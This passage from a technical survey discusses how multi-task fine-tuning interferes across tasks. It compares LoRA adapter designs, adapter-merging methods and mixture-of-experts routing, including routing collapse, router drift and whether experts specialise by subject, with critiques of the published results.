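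Separate adapters make it easier to add an ability because a new adapter does not change the existing ones. With a fourth adapter, for computing with code, the model answered one to five more questions correctly on each of four benchmarks, and the existing adapters stayed bit-for-bit identical. These gains are too small to show that the new adapter was very useful, but the older abilities did not visibly suffer. The model called the code adapter on only 2 of 80 tasks that needed no computation.

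Choosing the right adapter was easy here because a research job has recognisable stages. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which adapters store facts. They split a phone book of 64,000 tokens among many small adapters and compared these with one large adapter that was trained on the whole book and had the same total number of parameters. When the right small adapter was always chosen, the small adapters stayed accurate, while the large one ran out of capacity. They then gave each of 15 research papers its own adapter and chose among them by the similarity between the question and the paper's text. This method chose the wrong adapter so often that the system could do worse than one adapter trained on all the papers.

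### One larger adapter instead

A designer who has all the tasks' data at once can also train a single, larger adapter. The case for this came from attempts to find better ways to divide adapters.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *HydraLoRA*, split one rank-32 adapter for the language model LLaMA2-7B into four of rank 8, keeping the number of parameters the same. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 46.59 to 46.94. They then trained separate adapters on summarising, answering questions and extracting information. The $A$ matrices of the three came out alike while the $B$ matrices differed, so they proposed one shared $A$ with several $B$ matrices, called heads:

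$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i(x)\, B_i A$$

The router computes the weights $\omega_i(x)$ from the input with a softmax. At rank 8, one $A$ and three heads have as many parameters as an ordinary rank-16 adapter, but they scored 47.22 on MMLU, compared with 45.45 for the ordinary adapter.

The similarity of the $A$ matrices may be weak evidence that the tasks have much in common. $B$ starts at zero, and the gradient of $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so $A$ does not change on the first step and changes little soon after. If the adapters start from the same random $A$, their $A$ matrices will stay similar whatever the tasks are. Tian and colleagues suspected that initialisation contributed to the similarity. Whatever the cause, tasks that share $A$ are no longer isolated from each other. If training on task $k$ changes $A$ by $\delta A$, the output of head $j$ on its own task changes by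 $B_j\,\delta A\,h$.

*R-LoRA* (2025) kept this layout but made the heads differ more by starting them at different random values and applying separate dropout to each head's input. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training. *From Isolation to Alignment* (Liu, Chang and Wu, 2025), by the same three researchers, then questioned the whole approach. It removed the router from R-LoRA and added up the heads, a variant called M-LoRA. On five reasoning and language tasks with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, HydraLoRA averaged 74.04, R-LoRA 74.67 and M-LoRA 75.45. The M-LoRA heads were nearly copies of one another, with a median similarity above 0.85.

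M-LoRA does not separate tasks at all. Once training ends and dropout stops,

$$\sum_i B_i A\,x = \Big(\sum_i B_i\Big) A\,x$$

which is an ordinary adapter with the rank of $A$. Its advantage must come from the way it trains. An experiment that varied the router and dropout separately supports this. With dropout, removing the router raised the average from 74.67 to 75.45. Without dropout, removing it lowered the average from 74.04 to 73.82. Dropout was worth 1.63 points when there was no router and 0.63 when there was one. Several heads moving in the same direction probably also act like a larger step size, which the experiment did not test.

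They then asked whether a plain adapter would do as well if it were larger. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on ten kinds of task, from translation to reading comprehension, and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems outside the training data:

| Adapter design | Score |
|---|---|
| One LoRA, rank 8 | 37.05 |
| LoRA MoE (a router over whole adapters) | 40.30 |
| HydraLoRA | 41.46 |
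| One LoRA, rank 30 | 42.21 |
| R-LoRA | 42.24 |
| M-LoRA | 42.83 |

Liu and colleagues chose rank 30 to match the parameter count of the multi-head designs, which is 0.34% of the model. Based on the sizes of the adapted matrices, rank 30 comes to about 0.23%, so the plain adapter may even have been at a disadvantage. They took the LoRA MoE score from Tian and colleagues instead of running it again, and that design trains almost nine times as many parameters. The comparison shows that much of the reported benefit of routed adapters came from comparing them with a small single adapter. Rank matters a lot at this scale. On Qwen2.5-7B, going from rank 8 to rank 10 raised the score from 46.66 to 49.51, level with R-LoRA.

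The last step was to make the tasks more alike inside the shared adapter. For each task $i$ in a batch, Liu and colleagues take the vectors $Ax$, describe them by a mean and a variance in each dimension, and treat the result as a normal distribution $p_i$. They add a penalty to the language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p_j) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,p_i)\Big)$$

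$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. If every variance is 1, the penalty for a pair of tasks is half the squared distance between their means. The method, Align-LoRA, pulls the tasks' inputs to $B$ together but keeps the architecture of an ordinary adapter. A large $\lambda$ hurts performance because these inputs still need to differ somewhat between tasks.

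On eight tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary adapter averaged 76.48 and Align-LoRA averaged 80.06. When Align-LoRA's penalty aligned data from the same task instead of different tasks, the average was 78.12, so almost half of the gain came from smoothing unrelated to sharing between tasks. Align-LoRA beat M-LoRA by 1.55 points in the main experiment but by 0.63 in a repeat with three random seeds.

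### How far the results conflict

Shi and colleagues conclude that separate adapters preserve abilities that shared ones lose, while Liu and colleagues conclude that multi-task adapters do not need separation. However, their main experiments address different questions. In the retention test, the abilities are trained one after another, and the shared adapter never sees the old data again. In the Align-LoRA experiments, all the tasks are present throughout, so this kind of forgetting cannot occur. Align-LoRA depends on this because it can only compare the distributions of tasks that appear in the same batch. A developer who wants to update one task a month later still faces the retention problem.

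Liu and colleagues also did not test strict isolation, in which each task has an adapter that only that task can change. HydraLoRA and R-LoRA share $A$ and blend their heads for every token, and LoRA MoE learns which adapters to use. BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks outside the training set, which would have no adapter of their own under strict isolation. The results are good evidence against blending adapters with a learned router when one larger adapter would do, but weak evidence about systems where the task is known.

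The findings conflict on how much separate adapters help in joint training of tasks already known. WeAct's three adapters beat one rank-128 adapter by 6.74 points, but other comparisons suggest that the usual benefit is smaller. Tian and colleagues gained between 0.3 and 1.3 points on six measures by splitting one adapter into four. In the earlier GLUE test with RoBERTa, three separate adapters beat one larger shared adapter by 0.7 points.

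Li and colleagues found a benefit in joint reinforcement learning as well. Their system, DART, trains a tool-use adapter on text inside tool calls and a reasoning adapter on all other text. It beat jointly trained baselines, including designs that blend several adapters, on seven question-answering benchmarks and six benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. Here the boundary between the two abilities is visible in the text, and the capacity control described earlier rules out extra parameters as the explanation.

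How different the tasks are probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, Align-LoRA, which aligns the tasks, beat R-LoRA by 1.96 points on BIG-Bench Hard. When they trained on the ten more varied kinds of task, the lead was 0.58 points. None of their task sets combines abilities that alternate within one job, as planning and writing do in WeAct.

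### Merging adapters into one set of weights

A developer can avoid storing and switching between separately trained adapters by adding them all to the base model. For an input $h$ from task 1, the output then contains the extra term described earlier, here $B_2A_2h$. In WeAct's benchmarks, the best merge kept only about a fifth of the improvement that prescribed switching made over the prompted base model. Those merges were also compressed to rank 64, although the ranks of the three adapters add up to 128. Compression cannot fully explain the loss, because for each of the three abilities, an uncompressed sum also predicted the recorded text worse, on average, than the adapter for that ability.

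Merging does more damage as the number of adapters grows. Back and colleagues merged the adapters of one to five research papers, always including the ones a question needed, and answer quality fell with each added adapter. They used TIES, a common method that discards small weight changes, resolves conflicts in sign and merges the rest. Merging does have one use when adapter selection is unreliable, as merging the three most likely adapters brought performance back to about the level of a single adapter trained on everything.

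*Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) distinguishes two causes of the damage from merging adapters. The first is misalignment. Reordering the columns of $B$ and the rows of $A$ together doesn't change the product $BA$, so two adapters can store the same update in different orders. Averaging their $A$ matrices and their $B$ matrices separately then mixes unrelated rows and columns and gives a different update. Adding the products, $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, avoids this. The second is knowledge conflict, where the adapters have learned different things for the same part of the update, and no reordering can fix that.

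Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, try to prevent the unwanted term before training starts. If $H_1$ holds the vectors that task 1 feeds into a layer, one per row, they choose the $A$ matrix for task 2 by solving

$$\min_{A}\;\|A H_1^{\top}\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad AA^{\top}=I$$

The expression in bars is the total squared size of $A$'s output on task 1's vectors. The constraint stops $A$ from shrinking to zero. The solution is the $r$ directions in which those vectors have the smallest mean squared size. If they have a mean squared size of 9 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a rank-1 $A$ should point along the second axis.

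Zhang and Zhou use the solution only as a starting point, because keeping $A$ fixed there hurt accuracy on the new task. Fine-tuning then changed $A$ by at most about 14%. They merged eight GLUE tasks in RoBERTa-large, where the separate models averaged 88.05. A plain sum of the updates scored 70.04 with ordinary adapters and 76.59 with the new starting point, which recovers a little over a third of the drop caused by merging. The method needs sample data from the other tasks before training, so it cannot protect tasks that are still unknown at that point.

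Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, repair models after fine-tuning but before merging. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $\tau_i$ the change that fine-tuning on task $i$ made, and $f(x;\theta)$ the model's predicted probabilities. Starting from $\tau_i$, they train a new change $\tau$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\,D\big(f(x;\theta_0+\tau_i),\,f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_j}\,D\big(f(x;\theta_0),\,f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\big)$$

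$D$ measures the difference between two sets of predictions, and $\mathcal{D}_i$ is unlabelled data from task $i$. The first term preserves the specialist's behaviour on its own task, and the second makes it behave like the pretrained model on the other tasks. Adding the updates of seven other specialists to an image model specialised in reading house numbers lowered its accuracy from 97.6% to 41.0% with the original updates, and to 94.9% with the adapted ones.

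Merging all the specialists into one model is harder, and it gets worse as tasks are added. These are average accuracies for a smaller image model, ViT-B/32:

| Model | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 92.8 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Plain sum of updates | 71.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| TSV-M, a stronger merging method | 85.7 | 80.0 | 76.6 |
| TSV-M after adaptation | 88.9 | 83.7 | 82.1 |

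With the larger ViT-L/14, the gap between the separate specialists and the last method was 1.1 points at eight tasks and 3.4 at twenty.

Merging gave better averages with language models. Ramesh and colleagues merged five specialists built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The specialists averaged 66.5 on their own tasks, a plain sum scored 65.1, and the best merge after adaptation scored 68.9. Merging still caused some losses. The plain sum scored higher than the safety specialist on safety but dropped from 60.8 to 48.8 on instruction following. Even with adapted specialists, one of the best merges failed about a fifth of the instruction-following problems that the specialist had solved.

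This repair weakens the independence that made separate training attractive. Each specialist needs data from every other task, and adding a task would mean adapting all the existing specialists again so that they don't disturb it. Ramesh and colleagues also adapted their models on unlabelled test inputs. In one vision experiment, validation inputs worked nearly as well, raising accuracy from 85.4% to 88.0%, compared with 88.7% for test inputs.

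Other methods don't use a single fixed set of weights. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reweights the adapters for every input, so that unrelated ones have almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues keep a small separate component for each task. For fully fine-tuned models, they store the largest 10% of the differences between the merged model and each specialist. This nearly restored the specialists' accuracy with 4.5 times fewer parameters than separate copies. For LoRA, they skip merging and compress each rank-128 adapter to rank 16, with little loss. Both versions again require knowing which task an input belongs to.

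## Experts chosen by a router

An MoE layer needs no task labels because its router uses each token's vector to choose experts. This suits open conversations, where the task is not labeled. It also means the design reserves no expert for any task, so the separation between tasks depends on what the router learns during training.

### One training step

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The router is usually a single matrix that turns the token's vector into one score per expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax converts the scores into shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the layer uses only the two experts with the largest shares. Many designs rescale those two shares to sum to one, here 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is $y = 0.73\,E_1 + 0.27\,E_2$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two experts' outputs. Zhu and colleagues, who measured interference in a model for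 images and text, also add random noise to the scores during training so that the router sometimes selects other experts.

The backward pass starts from $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. For the parameters $\theta_i$ of a selected expert with share $g_i$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = g_i\, J_i^{\top}\delta$$

where $J_i$ holds the rates at which the expert's output changes with its parameters. Expert 1's gradient carries the factor 0.73 and expert 2's the factor 0.27. Experts 3 and 4 get no gradient. The router's score $s_i$ for a selected expert has the gradient

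$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,\delta^{\top}(E_i - y)$$

A gradient step therefore raises the score of an expert whose output would lower the loss more than the current blend does. If the layer uses only one expert and rescales its share to 1, then $E_i = y$ and the router gets no gradient. Gupta and colleagues, who use one expert per token, avoid this by multiplying the expert's output by its original softmax share.

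This process reinforces itself. An expert that does slightly better early on receives more tokens, so it trains more and improves further. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, use a common form of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\,F_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $P_i$ is expert $i$'s average softmax share over a batch of tokens, and $F_i$ is the fraction of those tokens that it received. The loss is 1 when all experts are used equally. If every token had the shares above and went only to expert 1, the loss would be 4 × 0.64, or about 2.6. $F_i$ comes from counting tokens and has no gradient, so training reduces the loss by lowering the shares of experts that receive many tokens. Developers multiply this loss by a small constant,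 0.2 in these experiments, and add it to the prediction loss.

Load balancing does not separate tasks. With two experts and two equally common tasks, the balancing loss is 1 whether each task has its own expert or both tasks spread their tokens evenly over both experts. When tasks differ in size, balancing can split a task across experts. If one task supplies 70% of the tokens, using four experts equally requires spreading that task over at least three.

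### Why the isolation is only partial

Let task $j$ give expert $i$ an average weight $a_i$ and task $k$ give it $b_i$. Each task's gradient on the expert carries its own weight as a factor, so the inner product of the two gradients, counted over the experts only, is roughly

$$\sum_i a_i\,b_i\; u_{j,i}^{\top}u_{k,i}$$

where $u_{j,i}$ is the gradient that task $j$ would have on expert $i$ at full weight. If the products $u_{j,i}^{\top}u_{k,i}$ are similar for all experts, the side effect of one task on the other scales with $\sum_i a_i b_i$, the routing overlap. For weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the overlap is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. Uniform routing gives 0.5. Only tasks with no expert in common have an overlap of zero.

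The comparison with 0.5 understates the benefit of routing here, because uniform routing also halves each task's effect on its own loss, which scales with $\sum_i a_i^2$. Dividing the overlap by the geometric mean of the two tasks' own terms corrects for this. The result is 1 for uniform routing, as in a single shared network, and 0.35 for the example, so the router removes about two-thirds of the relative interference on the experts.

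Forgetting depends on the same overlap. A training step on task $k$ changes expert $i$ in proportion to $b_i$, and that expert contributes to the output for task $j$ in proportion to $a_i$. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's update weaken the protection that low overlap gives, because an expert with a small weight can still take a large step.

Tasks can still interfere in the router and in the attention layers, which hold about a third of the weights in a block with the original Transformer's dimensions. Gupta and colleagues point out that a single router sends the same input to the same experts whatever the task, and that tasks compete to set its weights.

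### Routers that know the task

One answer is to build the task into the routing. In 2018, Ma, Zhao and colleagues, in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each task its own router, or gate, over a common set of experts. In their design, MMoE, task $k$ receives

$$f^k(x) = \sum_i g^k_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g^k(x) = \text{softmax}(W_k\,x)$$

and passes it to a small output network of its own. Every expert runs on every input, so MMoE saves no computation. The parameters it adds to an MoE with one gate are the extra matrices $W_k$.

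*Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts* tested its model, MMoE, on pairs of artificial regression tasks whose similarity could be controlled, with 200 runs per setting. When the two tasks were identical, a single shared gate did as well as one gate per task. As the tasks became less alike, the one-gate model got clearly worse, while MMoE hardly changed. The best runs of MMoE, the one-gate model and an ordinary shared network of equal size reached similar losses, which suggests that separate gates mainly made good solutions easier to find. In a live test on a recommendation system at Google, MMoE improved a measure of user satisfaction by 2.65% and a measure of engagement by 0.25% over the shared network.

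Separate gates allow tasks to use different experts but don't force them to. *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports this for the video recommender of the Chinese company Tencent, where MMoE's two gates gave the experts similar weights and no weight fell to zero. Tang and colleagues therefore assigned some experts by hand, giving each task private experts that other tasks' gates could not use, alongside shared experts open to all. They called this one-level design CGC. PLE stacks two such levels. An extra gate at the lower level combines the outputs of all its experts, private ones included, and feeds the result to the shared experts above.

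For four weeks they assigned users at random to different models. The table gives the change relative to separate single-task models:

| Model | Views per user | Watch time per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lower layers | −1.65% | −1.79% |
| MMoE | +1.94% | +1.73% |
| CGC (private and shared experts) | +3.92% | +2.75% |
| PLE (two levels) | +4.17% | +3.57% |

The gains of 2.23% and 1.84% that Tang and colleagues report for PLE in their abstract are relative to MMoE. Private experts clearly helped, but stricter isolation did not help more. In CGC, only one task can change a private expert. PLE did better than CGC, although its lower private experts also receive gradients from other tasks through the gate that combines them. PLE's second level could account for some of its lead over CGC.

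Gupta and colleagues brought task-specific gates to transformers in 2022. Their model has four experts per layer and one gate per task, and the gates for eight tasks add only 74,000 parameters to the experts' 21 million. On GLUE, an MoE with a single gate for all tasks matched the ordinary shared model's average of 82.1, while the MoE with task gates reached 82.5. The four smallest tasks gained more. On those, the ordinary model averaged 74.9, the MoE with a single gate 75.0, and the MoE with task gates 75.9.

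The benefit was larger when training included unrelated tasks. Two of the eight tasks, sentiment and grammatical acceptability, have little in common with the rest. Including them made small differences to the average score on the related small tasks, which fell by 0.47 points for the ordinary model but rose by 0.20 for the one-gate MoE and 0.97 for the task-gated MoE.

A new task has no gate of its own, so for two new datasets Gupta and colleagues reused the gate of the most similar old task, chosen by hand. With 235 examples of a science inference task, this gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the one-gate MoE and 86.8% for the ordinary shared model. With ten times as many examples, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate.

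Zhu and colleagues compared five kinds of information that a router could use. They replaced the matrices in a small transformer's attention and feed-forward parts with experts and trained it on three tasks:

| Router's input | Image classification, accuracy | Captioning, score | Masked words, perplexity (lower is better) | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all weights shared) | 68.3 | 18.2 | 5.86 | 1.0× |
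| None (separate weights per task) | 73.5 | 20.4 | 4.48 | 1.0× |
| Token | 72.7 | 20.9 | 4.96 | 2.2× |
| Token and its context | 73.1 | 21.5 | 4.86 | 2.6× |
| Modality | 72.6 | 21.8 | 5.06 | 1.0× |
| Task label | 73.2 | 21.2 | 4.56 | 1.0× |
| Eight attributes | 73.3 | 23.0 | 4.56 | 1.0× |

Routing by token recovered about 85% of the accuracy that image classification lost through sharing, but only about 65% of what masked-word prediction lost. Routing by task label recovered 94% of both. Captioning did better with any kind of routing than with fully separate weights, so it gained from sharing. Routing by task label is also fast, because all tokens of a task go to the same experts and the experts here are plain matrices, so software can add the chosen ones into a single matrix in advance.

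A task label is no use to the router if the task was absent from training. Zhu and colleagues therefore preferred to describe each token by eight yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the task's input includes images, so that a new task gets a description automatically. But the attributes mostly concern modality, so this router would treat planning and writing as the same task if both take text as input and produce text.

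General-purpose language models have neither private experts nor task gates, though many kept the shared expert, as in the Indic model described earlier. Their routers take only the token's vector as input. In a recommender, every task receives the same user and video, so tasks need separate gates to use different experts. In a language model, the text differs between tasks, and attention has already mixed the context into each token's vector before it reaches the router. A router could therefore in principle choose experts by task, though Nandakumar and colleagues cite work in which token-level routers often sorted text by shallow syntax.

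### The theory of 2026

Nandakumar and colleagues asked whether a transformer can give each task its own expert without task labels. In their model of language, a task consists of sentence patterns, such as "★ is in ★", and a table of facts to fill them, such as Paris and France. They prove that for any set of such tasks there is a one-layer MoE transformer, with one expert per task, that sends each partial sentence to its task's expert and puts almost all probability on valid next words. The expert for task $k$ needs at most

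$$L\,|T(k)| + N_f$$

neurons, where $L$ is the maximum pattern length, $|T(k)|$ the number of patterns for the task and $N_f$ a limit on the number of facts per task. In the construction, one attention head encodes the pattern and the other encodes the subject. The router reads only the pattern half, which is enough to identify the task.

The theorem concerns what a network can represent, and leaves open whether training would find such a network. The token vectors in the construction have length $2L$ times the total number of patterns. For 50 tasks with five patterns each, of up to ten words, each vector would contain 5,000 numbers, whereas the networks trained in the experiments used 30. The proof also needs a condition that the theorem omits. One of the paper's examples pairs "★ is in ★" with "★ is spoken widely in ★". The two patterns are identical up to and including "is", so at that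 point a router that reads only the pattern cannot yet distinguish the two tasks.

In the experiments, they trained one-layer networks on 10 to 40 relations from a public knowledge base, with up to nine experts. They compared the prediction loss alone, the prediction loss with load balancing, and the prediction loss with a task-routing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \log p_{x,e_x}$$

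Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_{x,e_x}$ is the share that the router gives to the expert assigned to token $x$'s task. With the task-routing loss, each task's tokens went mainly to one expert, whereas with either of the other two losses they scattered over the experts.

Accuracy was nevertheless about the same, mostly between 87% and 92%. In the 16 settings with more than one expert, models trained with the task-routing loss were on average about one point more accurate than those trained with the plain prediction loss. Models with a single expert reached 86% to 89%, so these tasks interfered little to begin with. The experiments always used fewer experts than tasks, so they never tested the theorem's case of one expert per task.

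Part of the scattering may come from the layer's design. Nandakumar and colleagues define the layer to output the chosen expert's result without multiplying it by the weight the router gave that expert, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient. If their code follows this definition, a router trained on that loss alone keeps its random starting parameters, and the scattering is weak evidence about models whose routers do learn.

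Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, avoid joint training altogether. They start from experts that are complete language models, each already trained on one domain and then frozen. A small gate $g$ combines the probabilities $\pi_k(x)$ that the experts assign to a text $x$:

$$\pi_g(x) = \sum_k g(x,k)\,\pi_k(x)$$

They assume that each expert is close to the distribution of its own domain and that future data is some mixture of the known domains. They then look for the gate that does best on the worst possible mixture, and prove that a gate with a bounded worst-case error exists. Because the experts never change, no domain can damage another's expert, but the experts also can't learn from each other.

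Their argument that this beats a single network is weaker. For domains $p_k$ in proportions $\lambda_k$, with mixture $p_\lambda$, every model $\pi$ satisfies

$$\sum_k \lambda_k D_{\text{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,\pi) = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\lambda\,\|\,\pi) + J$$

where $J$ measures how different the domains are from each other. Cortes and colleagues treat $J$ as an interference penalty that only a single network pays. But the identity holds for every probability distribution, including the gated one. Their bound for the gated model concerns its distance from the mixture, the first term on the right, which a large enough single network could also bring to zero.

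The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. In one, they trained three experts on Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, and compared the gated combination with a single network and a standard MoE, all with about 20 million parameters. The average losses per token over five runs were:

| Model | Different random seeds | Different data splits |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 5.306 ± 0.257 |
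| Standard MoE | 5.080 ± 0.009 | 5.245 ± 0.269 |
| Frozen experts with a gate | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 5.087 ± 0.141 |

The gated model led clearly when only the seed varied, but the spreads overlapped when the data varied. Cortes and colleagues attribute the standard MoE's disadvantage to interference through its shared layers, which fits the analysis above. Other causes are possible, because the gated model blends three complete language models for every text, and its gate reads the whole text before setting the weights. A mathematical constraint should keep the gate from gaining an advantage by seeing the words the experts must predict, but training enforces it only approximately.

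A larger test compared three experts of 1.6 billion parameters each with a single network of 4.9 billion. The gated model had a loss of 4.734, and the single network had a loss of 4.829. The gated model's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 114, which is poor for models of this size and suggests that training was short. It is unclear whether the advantage would hold with longer training.

### Routing collapse and router drift

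A layer that separates tasks well at one point in training can lose that separation later. In routing collapse, the router sends almost all tokens to a few experts. The other experts receive no gradient and don't improve, so the router keeps routing tokens elsewhere. The early mixtures of Jacobs and colleagues showed a mild form of this, leaving some experts unused. It also happens in image-generating models.

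Collapse brings interference back because the tasks share the few experts still in use. If two tasks have weights of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.1), the relative overlap is above 0.99, and the layer behaves like a single shared network with many idle parameters. Load balancing and noisy scores counteract collapse, but they don't necessarily separate the tasks, because balanced use of the experts is compatible with any amount of overlap. Private experts limit interference more directly, because no gate can send one task's inputs to another task's private experts.

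Router drift can occur even if the experts never change. Suppose the router has the weights (1, 0) for expert 1 and (0, 1) for expert 2, and a token from an old task has the vector (1, 0.6). Its scores are 1 and 0.6, so it goes to expert 1. The model then trains on a new task whose tokens look like (0.5, 1) and go to expert 2. If training adds half of that vector to the router's weights for expert 2, they become (0.25, 1.5), and the old token's score for expert 2 rises to 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15. The old token now goes to expert 2, which never learned the old task, even though expert 1 still has everything it learned.

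Freezing the router is not enough to prevent this, because the shared attention layers produce the router's input vectors. If new training changes those layers, the old token's vector may change enough that the router sends it to a different expert. The gates of Gupta and colleagues have the same problem, even though training on one task does not change the other tasks' gates. Routing by task label avoids the problem because the label does not pass through attention, as long as training on new tasks leaves the router's weights and the old labels' vectors fixed.

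Cortes and colleagues train their gate on data from all the domains, so training keeps correcting its routing for old domains. Adding a domain later would require retraining the gate with the old data still available.

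## Whether trained experts divide the work by task

The examples of collapse and drift assumed a router that had once separated its tasks. Since 2024, researchers have disputed whether the routers of trained language models do this at all. The dispute is about specialisation, meaning that a module in practice handles mainly one kind of input. Specialisation differs from isolation, which guarantees that training on one task doesn't change another task's parameters, and a module can have either property without the other. A private expert for translation is isolated because only the translation loss can change it, but the text it processes may range from law to football. If an expert gets 95% of its tokens from computer code, it is specialised, but training on the other 5% still changes its weights. An ordinary MoE layer has no isolated experts, so any protection against interference has to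 come from specialisation.

### What makes an expert belong to a task

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to link an expert to a task: the share of the task's tokens that the router sends to it, its effect on the model's output, and the damage from removing it. These can conflict, and the first is easy to misread. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses eight per token, so the average expert processes 12.5% of tokens. One expert processes 30% of mathematics tokens and 10% of all others, and mathematics makes up 5% of the training text. The router is three times as likely to send this expert a mathematics token as any other token, but only about 14% of the tokens the expert processes are mathematics.

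Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared which experts the router prefers with which experts most affect the output in three MoE models. They called an expert a domain expert if the router chose it often and confidently for one kind of text, and a driver expert if a small change to its routing score changed the model's predictions a lot. Most experts in use were neither. In DeepSeek-MoE, scaling down the routing scores of the domain experts lowered emotion-labelling accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%, and scaling down those of the driver experts lowered it to 51.5%. The experts that the router prefers for a task are therefore not necessarily the ones that matter most for it.

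Do, Le and Tran (2026) conclude in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* that such experts do exist, after testing ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They scored each expert by how often it processed mathematics questions and how strongly it favoured the tokens that most affected the model's loss. Tripling the routing weight of the top-scoring expert improved results on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro in all ten models, by 3% to 45%. But the score doesn't compare mathematics with other subjects, so an expert equally useful for history could also come top. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that one expert can matter a lot for mathematics, but only weak evidence that it specialises in the subject.

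### Routing by subject

The first detailed reports on open models reached different conclusions about whether experts divide the work by task. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) introduced Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. They counted how often each expert processed different kinds of text in the first, a middle and the last layer. The counts were almost the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Routing followed surface form more closely than subject. The Python word "self" often went to a single expert, and indentation in code always went to the same ones. In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

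*OpenMoE* (2024) also found little specialisation by subject and attributed much of the routing to the token itself, regardless of context. *OLMoE* (2024), by contrast, found experts that preferred certain kinds of text. In the model's seventh layer, one of the experts used most for books specialised in words for family members, which are common in books and rare in scientific papers. In such cases, it is hard to tell specialisation by subject from specialisation by vocabulary.

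Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, studied groups of experts instead of single experts. They used three models: OLMoE (7 billion parameters, 64 experts per layer, eight per token), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion, 64 experts, six per token plus two shared experts) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion, 128 experts, eight per token). They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and averaged each expert's routing weight within each domain. They compared the top experts of each pair of domains by the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

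The index averaged 0.87 in all three models. Two domains that share seven of their eight top experts have an index of 7/9, or 0.78, so a typical pair shared seven or all eight. Two random sets of eight out of 64 would share about one, for an index of about 0.07. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the recurring experts a standing committee. Members must be among the top experts in at least eight of the nine domains, and no other candidate may beat them on both average rank and consistency of rank. In the nine layers they highlight, committees had two to five members and received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" were routed to committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

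The 70.5% is the combined share of the routing weight that went to four experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That model uses six experts per token, so four experts that the router always chose would get 67% even if it weighted all six equally. The figure therefore shows that the router chose the same four experts for almost every question, but it is little evidence of how heavily the router weighted them. In seven of OLMoE's 16 layers, the committee was only one expert, with 15% to 22% of the weight.

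They then masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one. The share of questions without any answer rose from 3% to more than a third. With the late-layer committee masked, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. Masking therefore probably damaged the model's ability to answer in the required form as well as its knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with masking random experts or equally busy ones outside the committee. Removing any heavily used expert might do similar damage.

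A more serious limit is that they read the routing at the last token of each question by default. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words, so the last token may be identical in every subject. To check this, they repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found committees of one to four experts, but most of the members had changed. In the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the MMLU committees have 32 members, and only eight of them are also on the web-text committee of the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. The model thus has a few experts it uses for both kinds of text, but much of the committee seems tied to the format of the test.

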